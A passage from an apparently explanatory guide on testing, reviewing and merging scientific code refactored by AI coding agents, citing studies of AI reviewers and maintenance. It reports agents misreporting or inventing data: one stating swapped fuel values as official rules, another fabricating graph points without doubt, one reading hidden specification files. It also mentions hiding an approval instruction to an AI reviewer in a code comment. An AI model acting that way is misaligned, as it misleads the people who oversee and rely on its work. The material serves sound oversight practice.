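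Sharing knowledge is harder to delegate to agents than detecting defects. An agent can write an explanation of every change, but colleagues learn from it only if they read it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. The advantage largely disappeared when participants had to extend the code without the agent. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal exchanges and recommends replacing them with pair programming and mentoring, both of which also take expert time.

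He also concedes that one security problem has no full solution. Someone can hide an instruction to an AI reviewer in a code comment, telling it to approve the change. This is a smaller risk for a group that merges only its own agents' work than for an open-source project that accepts changes from strangers.

Monperrus is closer to his critics on architecture than his title suggests. He wants design documents and separate architecture reviews to protect a program's structure, because reviewers who read one change at a time mostly comment on surface details. A maintainer can accept this and still require a person to read certain code.

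### Three projects that went without it

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) reports that a 717,725-line coding agent written in TypeScript was refactored without anyone reviewing the new code. Closing one of the application's panels used to stop the model's answer midway. After the refactor, the answer continued in the background and the user could rejoin it later. Much of the surrounding code had relied on the old behavior, and the change touched 189 files.

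The agent wrote a specification and checked it against the source code in 14 rounds, until it found nothing to correct. It then wrote the code, fixed compiler and test errors, and compared the code with the specification in 17 more rounds. Before anyone ran the program, these audits led to 116 corrections in the code and about 85 in the specification, including estimates for five rounds whose records were lost. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. Reading the 23,663 added lines would have taken 59 to 118 hours.

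The existing unit tests showed no regression, and no bug appeared on the first run or in roughly 30 later sessions. But if a bug occurred in one session in ten, 31 sessions would still all be clean about 4% of the time. The record therefore makes failure rates above roughly 10% a session unlikely, but is only weak evidence against lower ones. Lower rates matter here because the change involved race conditions, which are faults that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order and may show up once in thousands of sessions.

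The audit counts don't settle the matter either. The model reported three or four errors in the code in each of rounds 10 to 14, ten in round 15, and none in the last two rounds. The code may still contain errors that the same model did not detect. Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent, and he is also the application's only developer. He acknowledges that the report is not independent and has published the logs.

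Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform that handled notes, scheduling and payroll. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written it herself. She approved each proposed approach, had a second agent review the code, tried the result on a private test site and decided what went live. File permissions and the platform's architecture prevented the agents from accessing patient data.

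This worked for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended, but failed for things she could judge only from reports that other software produced. Several monitors checked that steps in a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if ten checks out of a hundred crashed and the other ninety passed, it would show 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

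An experienced programmer who read the code for those monitors might have noticed what it did not measure. Monitors and reporting scripts are usually far shorter than the system they track, so reading them would probably have taken hours rather than months.

The largest of the three projects had much stronger tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the Zig language to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. In May 2026, Claude agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days and added more than a million lines. At their fastest they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and a person would need three to six and a half hours to read that many.

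Sumner read the translation guide himself, tried the process on three files first and watched the agents' output for problems. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. His main check was Bun's existing test suite, which has about a million assertions and could test both the Zig and Rust versions because it is written in TypeScript. At least two AI reviewers also examined each change. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the compiler still reported about 1,600 errors after the first pass.

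The Rust compiler did not flag one of the errors that the AI reviewers caught. The code passed a block of memory to a C library, then released it while the library was still using it. The compiler cannot check what a C library does with memory, so a human reader with little time could start with the code where Rust and C interact.

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his own installation on 19 July, but the newest numbered release of Bun on GitHub still dated from 12 May, so most other users had little chance by then to find faults. Sumner writes that after merging the port, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings. The million assertions and the earlier reviewers had therefore not caught everything. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun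 and makes Claude.

GAMESS and Bun are better examples for a maintainer to follow than the other two projects, because both had large test suites before the agents started. Bun also had an advantage over GAMESS, because its worst faults are crashes and memory leaks, which users notice.

### Code that still needs a full reading

A person should read every line of code where a mistake could pass all the checks. Such code is usually a small part of a change, and most of it falls into five categories.

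Line-by-line reading is worthwhile for new numerical formulas because they have no old version to match, and a tuned number can pass a tolerance comparison. These formulas also tend to be short. A cosmologist could read all of CLAX-PT in 5 to 11 hours, and the part where the agent stalled in much less time. The reader should check the code against the published equations, not against the agent's description of it.

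Code that runs in parallel can pass a test by luck. This loop calculates how fast ice melts at each point:

```fortran
!$omp parallel do
do i = 1, n
  t = temp(i) - 273.15d0
  melt(i) = rate*max(t, 0.0d0)
end do
```

The first line divides the loop among several threads. By default they all share the variable `t`, so one thread can overwrite its value before another has used it. Adding `private(t)` to the first line gives each thread its own copy. Without `private(t)`, the loop is always right on one thread and often right on several, because many compilers happen to keep `t` where other threads can't reach it. The error may appear only after someone changes the compiler. If it affects one run in a thousand, a hundred test runs have about a 10% chance of exposing it. Race detectors help only with code that a test runs. A search for `!$omp` lists every loop of this type, and the maintainer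 can add to that list the calls that exchange data between processes.

Security boundaries are the places where a program accepts input from people it shouldn't trust, or decides who may see what. Tests usually confirm that permitted users can do their work, but attackers try things nobody thought to test. In the healthcare project, the existing checks missed 15 of 84 items from public security standards. Many simulation codes have few such boundaries, but examples include a web page for submitting runs and a script that builds system commands from a user's settings. Someone with security experience, who may not be the domain expert, should read the code at these boundaries.

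Tests and reference data determine whether all the other code passes, but nobody can read all of them in a large project. The 11,000 lines of generated tests for the web application described earlier would take 28 to 55 hours to read. The reader can concentrate on the script that compares results, the tolerances, the list of output lines that the comparison ignores, and every change to an expected value. Reviewers can check the rest by planting errors in the code and seeing whether the tests catch them. This reading should come first, because a fault in the comparison script makes passing tests a weaker reason to leave other code unread.

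Finally, a person has to read changed code that no check executes, such as `rain` in the toy weather model. A script can find these lines by comparing the change with a coverage report. If the tests run 90% of a conversion the size of GAMESS, about 5,600 lines remain, which take 14 to 28 hours to read. Reading a random tenth of the conversion would take just as long, but the tests already run most of that code. If there are too many lines to read, the agent can write tests that run more of the code, or the maintainer can leave the untested options out of the change.

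Experts should also read an agent's code before its explanation of that code. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, code authors had added notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found barely any defects in those changes. AgileConnection considered two explanations: authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less careful. A check of 300 of these reviews favoured the first explanation. Misleading notes are a greater worry with agents, because they can write convincing reasons for wrong code, as Schwartz found with Claude.

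## Using AI agents to review other agents' code

An AI reviewer is an agent that inspects and comments on code, whoever wrote it. It can look at all the code when a maintainer reads only the riskiest parts. It can catch a wrong index before an hour of testing begins. It can also reject correct code, and it may miss the same errors as the coding agent that made them. How much expert time it saves depends largely on how the maintainer sets it up and who has to check its findings.

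### Setting up a reviewer

An agent that has just written code still has the whole conversation in its context window, including its reasons for each decision. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a new session without that history finds more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written and that had been planted with 150 errors. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are right. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. Song first reported that the new session also beat a single review in the original session, but withdrew the claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records. Starting a new session takes almost no extra effort, so it is still a sensible default. But no set-up found more than 29% of the errors in an average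 review, and nobody checked by hand the automatic program that matched findings to errors.

The reviewer also needs the plan and the design constraints, because without them it can judge only whether the code looks plausible. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) had four AI reviewers each examine five short functions five times without a specification. Each function broke a convention from a professional field. One swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude approved it all five times and stated the swapped values as the official rule, while Gemini caught the swap every time. Another function broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and none of the four reviewers ever noticed.

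In an earlier trial, Zietsman had to delete the conventions from the functions' descriptions because the reviewer was simply comparing the code with the description. A maintainer, however, wants the reviewer to make that comparison. For example, ocean models may differ on whether heat flowing into the water counts as positive or negative. Either choice is reasonable, so a reviewer can spot a mix-up only if someone has written the convention down.

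Finally, a reviewer should give evidence for each finding. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers for hardware designs, found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct code. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved the results more than any other change it tried. It also advises teams to treat a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify. The instructions for a review of the toy weather model might read:

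```text
Read SPEC.md and the changed files in src/physics.
Does any routine still read a global array that this
refactor has moved into an argument list?
For each finding, give the file, the line and a
configuration in which the result would be wrong.
If you find nothing, list the routines you checked.
```

The question is narrow enough for the reviewer to check every routine, and it should lead the reviewer to `rain`. The requested configuration gives the maintainer something to run. The last line makes it possible to check a clean report too, because a script can compare the list with the routines in the directory.

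### One reviewer, a specialist or a panel

A general reviewer looks for any kind of fault, while a specialist looks for only one kind. A panel is several specialists reviewing the same change. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a commercial panel in which each agent looks for a different class of issue, and a further step checks the findings against the code's actual behaviour to remove false alarms.

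Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code*, compared a single specialist with a panel. They prepared six small refactors of three libraries written in Rust. Each had a correct patch and a faulty one with a small planted change in behaviour. One refactor replaced a call to a helper function:

```rust
self.r.next_back().map(edge_index)       // original
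self.r.next_back().map(EdgeIndex::new)   // correct patch
self.r.nth_back(1).map(EdgeIndex::new)   // faulty patch
```

The correct patch takes the last item in a list, as the original code did, while the faulty patch takes the one before it. Both compile and make the requested replacement.

All the reviewers used the same model, with instructions to specialise in memory ownership, concurrency or performance. Patches that passed review went on to the tests.

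| Set-up | Faulty patches rejected at review | Correct patches rejected at review | Model calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | No review | No review | 0 | 149 s |
| One designated specialist | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 12 | 130 s |
| Specialists chosen by rules | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 12 | 163 s |
| Fixed panel | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 24 | 225 s |

No specialist reviewed the faulty patch above because nothing in it matched the rules for selecting specialists, but the tests then caught it. The panel rejected two correct patches because its performance specialist suspected, without any speed measurements, that a new or relocated function would slow the program. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such a concern should lead to a benchmark, while a specific error in behaviour can justify rejecting the patch.

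A review panel in which any member can block a change becomes stricter with each added member. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of correct patches, independently of one another, together they reject 27% of them. A maintainer can avoid many of these wrong rejections by letting a finding block a merge only if it comes with a failing test, and treating other findings as advice.

The experiment is too small to rank the set-ups, because it used only twelve patches and each set-up handled each patch once. A specialist that missed a third of such faults would still catch all six about 9% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also kept only faults that an existing test could detect, so the results show that a reviewer can find some errors earlier than the tests, but not that it can find errors the tests miss. *RTLReviewBench* gives another reason for caution, because its artificial errors hid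 weaknesses in the reviewers.

Earlier detection can still save computing time. A review adds time to every patch but avoids a test run for each faulty patch it stops, so it saves time overall roughly when the share of faulty patches exceeds the review time divided by the test time. Zheng and colleagues put this break-even share at about 39% for the designated specialist, which is high because the tests took only seconds. It would be 8% for a two-minute review and a 25-minute test suite, the length of the standard GAMESS tests. These figures leave out the time people spend on false rejections.

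### What happens to the comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers made such comments too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code were questions about the author's intentions. Another 4% to 6% of human comments explained project conventions or pointed to existing examples. In a scientific codebase, asking why a change removes a strange constant may be more useful than suggesting a tidier way to write the change.

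Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. But they left about five AI suggestions unused for each one they adopted, and a maintainer who has to read them all may lose much of the time the useful ones save.

An unused suggestion isn't necessarily wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that had received a reply but weren't adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary or addressed something already handled. For another 24.0%, the developer made a different fix, so the AI reviewer had often identified a real problem.

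Adopted AI suggestions also made the code slightly more complicated. Zhong and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through code and rises by one with each added `if`. Every 100 adopted suggestions from AI reviewers added about 4 paths and 24 lines of code, while every 100 from people removed about 6 paths and added 9 lines. The differences are small, and an extra path may be a check that the code needed, but each new branch in a numerical program is another case to test.

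The study contains little evidence about agents reviewing other agents' code. Only 928 of the conversations began with an AI reviewer commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests in projects with AI-generated code. Of the 281 pull requests that only review agents had commented on, 45.2% were merged, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers also searched the comments on 98 abandoned, agent-reviewed pull requests for keywords that suggest a serious problem, such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance. In 59 of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments counted as useful by this measure.

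Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they did not calculate the signal for merged pull requests, whose comments may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also leave a pull request to the bots because they have already lost interest in it. The difference in merge rates is therefore a correlation, and is weak evidence of whether the AI reviewers found the defects.

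Counting comments doesn't settle that question either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its panel of AI reviewers. Anthropic sells the product, and the figure doesn't show how many of the comments were right. The panel cannot approve a pull request, so a person still makes that decision.

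### Why two approvals may be worth only one

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain a defect. Two reviewers each miss 20% of the defects and approve every correct change. The first reviewer alone lets 20 defective changes through. What the second adds depends on whether it misses the same ones:

| How the second reviewer's misses relate to the first's | Defects that both miss | Defective share of the changes both approve |
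|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 of 100 | 0.4% |
| Misses half of what the first missed | 10 of 100 | 1.1% |
| Misses exactly the same defects | 20 of 100 | 2.2% |

In the last row, the second approval adds nothing, because one reviewer alone would have left the same 2.2%. Two reviewers built on the same model are likely to be closer to this row than to the first. They were trained on the same data, so if one misinterprets a convention, the other probably does too. Calling one a physics expert and the other a performance expert changes what they look for but doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

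A second review helps somewhat more when a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same 150 planted errors. One Claude review in a new session found 56. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it to 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, the expected total would have been about 96.

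Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The choice of runs also matters, because the three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. On the ten programs, excluding the tutorials and scripts, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 when it reviewed its own work. The case for a second model is therefore weaker for code than for the full set. The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

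Different models can also share a gap, as all four of Zietsman's reviewers did with the diagnosis codes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A test based on an outside reference is better evidence than another model's review.

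A maintainer can measure the overlap between two reviewers on the project's own code by undoing 20 old bug fixes, each in a separate copy, and asking both reviewers to examine every copy. If both miss the same four bugs and catch the rest, the second reviewer has added nothing. Using real bugs also avoids the problem that *RTLReviewBench* found with artificial ones. The copies need to exclude the later history and any notes about the fix. In one of Zietsman's trials, Gemini read the specification files from the disk before answering, and he had to repeat the trial with access blocked. If the code is public, the models may also have seen the fixes in training, so the results may be too favourable.

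In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of the 377 respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so self-review often comes on top of human review. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, and without that data the others have little way of telling whether the AI reviews work.

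### Which expert tasks an AI reviewer can take over

An AI reviewer can take over the first reading of routine changes, provided the tests still run afterwards. It can look for slips such as a wrong index or a changed boundary, and send the change back before an expert sees it. It can compare the change with the plan item by item and report files the plan did not mention. It can also check the change against written rules that are hard to script, and search the whole program for repeats of a known mistake, as the GAMESS team did with the packed labels. A person can quickly confirm the findings from these tasks by opening a file or running a test.

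AI reviewers sometimes find errors that automated checks cannot. In the Bun port, they caught a memory error that the Rust compiler could not detect, but this is a single example from the company that makes the model. Maintainers most need an expert for errors that have already passed the tests of a large scientific program, and none of these studies measures how often an AI reviewer finds them.

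No one has shown that an AI reviewer can replace the expert on questions that depend on unwritten knowledge, such as whether a formula suits the physics, whether a numerical difference is acceptable, or whether an untested option still matters to users. Monperrus would let agents approve refactors on their own, but an AI reviewer that approves an invasive refactor may have no more information about those questions than the agent that wrote it. An AI reviewer's approval is therefore not a reason to skip code that would otherwise need a full reading.

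A maintainer can collect the missing evidence while experts continue to read that code. The AI reviewer examines each change first, and the expert then reads it without seeing the AI's comments. Someone records which confirmed defects each of them found. If after several months the AI reviewer has caught every defect the expert found in a certain kind of change, the maintainer can try having experts read only a sample of those changes. If the expert keeps finding wrong signs in new formulas that the AI reviewer approved, an expert still needs to read all new formulas.

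## Merging the change and keeping the code maintainable

After testing and review, someone has to decide whether to merge the change into the shared code. Until then, a mistake can be undone by discarding the branch. Once the change is merged, colleagues build on it, users run it, and published results may depend on it. The next agent also starts from the merged code, even if nobody has read all of it.

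### Who may merge

A person should decide whether to merge the change, and preferably not the person who directed the agent. Bhave and colleagues wrote rules for this decision and tried them on TMAP8, a program that predicts how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through reactor materials. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, a nuclear industry standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify a change. Under the rules, whoever directs the agent counts as the author of everything it writes and is responsible for the change, so somebody else has to review it. An agent may comment on the code, but its review does not meet the requirement.

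The rules also require each change to have a linked issue that explains its purpose, design and expected effects. Each commit records how much AI contributed, and the logs of the agent's sessions go into the repository. Continuous integration then runs TMAP8's full set of test problems, and any change that fails is sent back. Because agents overlooked some written instructions in long sessions, Bhave and colleagues recommend enforcing mandatory steps with scripts that run before each commit, and using access controls to stop agents from merging into protected branches.

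Many research programs have only one active developer, who would have to direct the agent, review its work and merge it. A colleague from another project could still compare the stated purpose of the change with the plots and test results, which takes much less knowledge of the code than reading the code itself.

### Two validation cases for TMAP8

Bhave and colleagues tested the rules on two validation cases, in which TMAP8 had to reproduce published experiments. The first modeled tritium escaping from lithium titanate, a ceramic, after neutrons had damaged it. The damage traps tritium, and heating repairs the damage and releases the tritium. The experimenters had published a model, so Claude Code only had to translate it. But the agent left out the term for the repair of damage, repeating a gap in the original paper, and the translated model trapped too much tritium. Critical human review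 and extensive testing revealed the error, which automated checks alone had not.

The team later fitted the model's parameters to the measurements, which reduced its typical error from 23.1% to 9.2%. If the term had still been missing, changes to other parameters during the fit might have partly hidden the fault, much as the number 0.27 did in CLAX-PT.

In the second case, OpenAI's Codex had to help explain how deuterium, a form of hydrogen, escapes from tungsten that has a thin oxide layer. No published model of this existed. The agent proposed treating the oxide as a separate region. The developer found this needlessly complicated and replaced it with a simpler, continuous description. The agent also had to read measurements off a published graph, but it skipped some points and invented others without expressing doubt, so the developers read the graph by hand. The measurements were the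 reference for the whole case, so the invented points could have made a wrong model look right.

With an agent, a developer who barely knew the physical model needed about six hours, while a comparable case had once taken an experienced contributor four to five days. Bhave and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled comparison. Most of the saving came from formatting, plotting, documentation and test files. They report that scientific oversight took no less effort, because the developer still had to choose the direction, simplify the agent's models and check results that now arrived faster.

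They did not measure that effort, and two cases without a comparison group cannot show how much the rules helped. Both cases mainly added input files and scripts to a working program. An invasive refactor changes the program itself, so it probably needs at least as much oversight.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers say they want different evidence when they think an AI wrote the code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked developers the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), examines when reviewers decline to spend time on these pull requests. Both papers report 239 respondents with identical demographics, so they appear to draw on a single survey and aren't independent evidence.

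| Reviewers' answer | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Must reason through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve and note a remaining uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would block the change until someone resolves the uncertainty | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
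| Would accept a refactor that passes its tests without more explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

The last row shows the largest drop among the eight kinds of change in the survey. More respondents said they would run or inspect the tests for AI-written code (65.0%) than for human-written code (52.1%), but fewer accepted a pass as sufficient.

Respondents held people, rather than the tool, responsible for AI-written code. When deciding how far to trust the code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, and 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. A third wanted a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change, twice as many as for human-written code. The share who wanted a named maintenance owner was about 13% for both kinds of code, so a name alone seems to offer little reassurance.

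Rahman and colleagues found that 64.9% of respondents tend to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if its description is vague or generic. Half do so if the pull request is very large and not divided into clear parts, or if it changes behaviour without adding tests. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

These answers are self-reported, and the questions about AI came second, which may have exaggerated the differences. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. The survey is more useful for deciding what to provide than for measuring how strict reviewers are.

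### A description that a reviewer can check

The description should let the person who merges compare the change with its purpose. For one step of the refactor in the toy weather model, it might read:

```text
Intent: heat and rain now receive the temperature as an
  argument. Results must not change.
Deferred: the array still lives in module state. The next
  pull request moves it and deletes the old copy.
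Tests: 40 of 40 runs identical to version 8.2, at this commit.
Not tested: the snow option. A. Silva read its code in full.
Known issues: the build takes a minute longer.
Written by the agent, except main.f90, edited by hand.
Owner: A. Silva can explain and maintain this change.
```

The deferred items are especially useful because a reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't see what the agent left undone. The test results should link to the continuous integration run, so nobody has to rely on the agent's report. An agent can draft most of the text, but the owner should write or correct the statement of intent. In the TMAP8 work, Bhave and colleagues found that AI-written summaries of the session logs shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

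### Merging in steps that can be undone

A very large merge is hard to undo once other people have built on it. The maintainer can divide the change into smaller merges that each leave a working program, and these can coincide with the plan's approval points. For the toy model's temperature array, the order could be:

1. Merge the tests and the reference output from the old program.
2. Convert `heat`, `rain` and the other routines to receive the temperature as an argument, a few at a time. The array stays in `state`, and the main program passes it on.
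3. Move the array into the main program and delete it from `state` in a single commit.

During the second step, forgetting to convert a routine does no harm, because `state` still holds the only copy of the temperature. The third step is the risky one, but it is small, and the compiler will reject any routine that still uses the old array. If the step causes trouble anyway, `git revert` creates a new commit that undoes it and leaves the earlier conversions in place.

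The agent should first convert the routines that call no others. Otherwise, a converted routine could change the temperature through its argument and then call an unconverted routine that reads the same array from `state`. Fortran forbids this, and a compiler that relies on this rule may produce wrong results.

Some small changes are also difficult to undo. If the new version writes restart files in a new format, the old version can't continue those runs. The maintainer can first merge code that reads both formats, and start writing the new one only when the project is unlikely to go back to the old version. An old numerical routine can stay in the program behind a switch for one release, as the CPU kernels did during the CReSS port. The old routine should have a removal date, because until it is removed, every change to that routine has to cover two versions.

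Reverting a merge does not correct results that people have already calculated with the merged code. If the program writes its commit identifier into every output file, the maintainer can tell users which runs to repeat.

### Longer runs before and after release

Some faults, like the wrong constant in the FESOM2 port, appear only in runs longer than any test that runs with every merge. A slow drift can take even longer to appear. A false warming of 0.0001 K a day adds 0.001 K in a ten-day run, which is easy to miss, but more than 3.5 K in a simulated century.

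Before a release, the maintainer should run the new version at production settings on the kind of machine users have. For a climate model, the run should cover at least a full year and include a stop and a restart. One run of each widely used configuration is more informative than several runs of the same one.

If the short tests gave identical output, the long run should too. If it doesn't, the first saved output that differs shows roughly when the program reached a faulty branch the short tests missed. If the change altered the rounding, an expert has to compare averages and the energy and water budgets, using limits from the plan.

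A century-long run usually takes too much computing time to repeat for every merge, but it may be practical once per release. If it fails after 32 merges, bisection, which the agent used on GAMESS, finds the responsible merge in five more runs. Each may be much shorter than a century if the fault appears early. Bisection works only if the program runs after every merge, which is another reason to merge in small steps.

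The old version should stay installed for a while after the release so a group can run its first real study with both versions. This tests a combination of settings and input data that nobody chose as a test.

### Do agents make later changes harder?

Reading less code saves time immediately, but problems may not appear until the next change. Rahman and colleagues call this risk "understanding and ownership debt". It builds up when a team merges code whose design nobody can justify and whose later changes nobody can take responsibility for. Their survey shows that reviewers worry about this, but it doesn't show how often it causes trouble.

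Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured part of the effect of agent-written code on later maintenance. They collected 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The instructions and tests were the same both times, so the difference in results shows the effect of the earlier code. Five agent systems with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

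An attempt succeeded if it completed the new task and all tests from the earlier tasks also passed:

| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The overall loss came from errors that the agents left behind and almost never repaired. Part of the gap in the second row comes from how success is defined, because an inherited failure counts against the next attempt. But those failures also made the new task itself harder, and agents solved it 7.6 percentage points less often. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well as with the developers' code.

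Pan and colleagues conclude that maintainers can protect later work by keeping earlier tests passing, rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. One of their own examples shows a limit of that advice. Claude Code had to make a Python 2 scheduling library work in Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers had solved this with one definition for the whole file, while the agent changed only the calls that its task used:

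```python
xrange = range                 # developers: covers the whole file
for i in range(0, to_test):    # agent: changes this call only
```

Both solutions passed the tests for this task and the next. The project later gained new code that used `xrange`. Claude Code then had to let users end a weekday range with `sun`. It succeeded when it started from the developers' version, but 8 of 10 tests failed when it started from its own, because Python could not find the missing names. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the later code with their own definition in place. Still, a reviewer could have prevented the failure, which the tests at the time could not, by asking whether the whole file now worked in Python 3.

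The agents never saw the tests used to judge their work, so they might have noticed and fixed more of their errors in an ordinary project. But scientific programs often have requirements that no test covers, and an agent can break those without knowing it too. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the researchers excluded refactors that leave behaviour unchanged. The result therefore provides little evidence about an invasive refactor of a million-line Fortran program.

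### What people lose when an agent writes the code

Agents also did all the later work in that experiment, so it could not show whether people still understood the programs. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested this in an online study of people who wrote code with and without an agent. Participants answered questions about their own code and then extended it without help.

People who used an agent produced more accurate first programs than people who didn't, but understood them less well. They also did better at the extension task, apparently because more of them started from working code. After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first program, the agent users did worse at the extension than those without an agent. Among agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less.

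The loss of understanding may be smaller in an established project, because an experienced maintainer knows far more about the program than an experiment participant who is new to the task. It could be larger for a doctoral student who joins after agents have rewritten half the code. A working program is poor evidence that its author understands it. Participants understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, so a maintainer has reason to send back a correct but complicated solution.

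### Landmarks for human readers

Scientists who work with agents have started to mark the parts of a project that people should read, which O'Brien calls landmarks. For the four scientists described earlier, these ranged from hand-typed commit messages to chat logs. Each system worked for its owner, but a newcomer might not recognise it. One scientist's script is full of comments that an agent wrote and he never read. He keeps them as context for later agents, but a collaborator could easily mistake them for his own explanation.

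O'Brien expects such private conventions to make collaboration harder, though she has no direct evidence yet. She recommends that teams agree which material is for people and which is for agents. A maintainer could record this in a short file at the top of the repository, noting, for example, that a person writes every commit message on the main branch, that the design documents explain why the code is as it is, and that people can ignore the folder of agent notes. The maintainer could also list which parts a person has reviewed closely and which the team accepted on tests alone, so the next developer knows where to be more careful.

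### Can future agents do the maintenance?

Some maintainers may decide that none of this matters, because agents will make the next change too. The best evidence for that view is the experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which agents had no measurable trouble with agent-written code that passed its tests. An agent can also explain an unfamiliar routine within minutes, so people have less need to remember how each routine works.

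But an agent learns from existing code, including its mistakes. In another of Pan and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote code that split text into lines but lost the line endings. In the next task, it found that code and copied the faulty method into a second function. The wrong value stated as fact in a comment in the FESOM2 port could have spread in the same way.

The code may not contain the reason for a decision, such as the choice of an unusual constant, and then an agent can only guess it. Future agents can do much of the work of finding out how the code operates, but they depend on people to record why it was written that way. People also still have to decide which physical effects the program should include and whether its new results are acceptable.

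### What the maintainer still has to know

To judge the next change, the maintainer has to know what each major part of the program is meant to calculate, which approximations it makes, and where they stop being valid. They also need to know why the data flows as it does, which odd-looking lines are deliberate, which options users depend on, and what the tests leave out. They don't need to remember wrapper syntax or build script details, because an agent can look those up. Structural checks can also catch many violations of the design constraints.

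A colleague can check whether the owner of a change has this knowledge by asking a few questions before the merge. For the toy model, they could ask what happens to the rain if `heat` runs after `rain`, which routines would need a second temperature field, and which test would fail if the cloud scheme read an outdated array. The owner should answer without the agent, then check the answers against the program. If they can't answer a question, they should read that part of the code before the merge. Nobody has tested whether such questions prevent later faults, but they take only about ten minutes.

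## Dividing expert hours across the checks: a worked example

Expert time is most useful where the other checks fail. The projects described so far give some idea of where that happens. Each row below lists a defect and what exposed it:

| Program | Defect | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| GAMESS | Single numbers passed to routines that expect arrays | Strict compiler setting |
| GAMESS | Packed indices declared as real numbers | First standard test |
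| CReSS | Branch left out of one kernel's test program | Run of the full model |
| NICAM | Surface temperature never reconstructed at the start | Coupled run of all the physics packages |
| FESOM2 | Time-stepping constant of 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.1 | Run of several months at the production time step |
| GAMESS | Integer flag missing on both sides of a comparison | People standardising the build |
| CLAX-PT | Pattern blurred equally in all directions | Physicist who questioned the code's structure |
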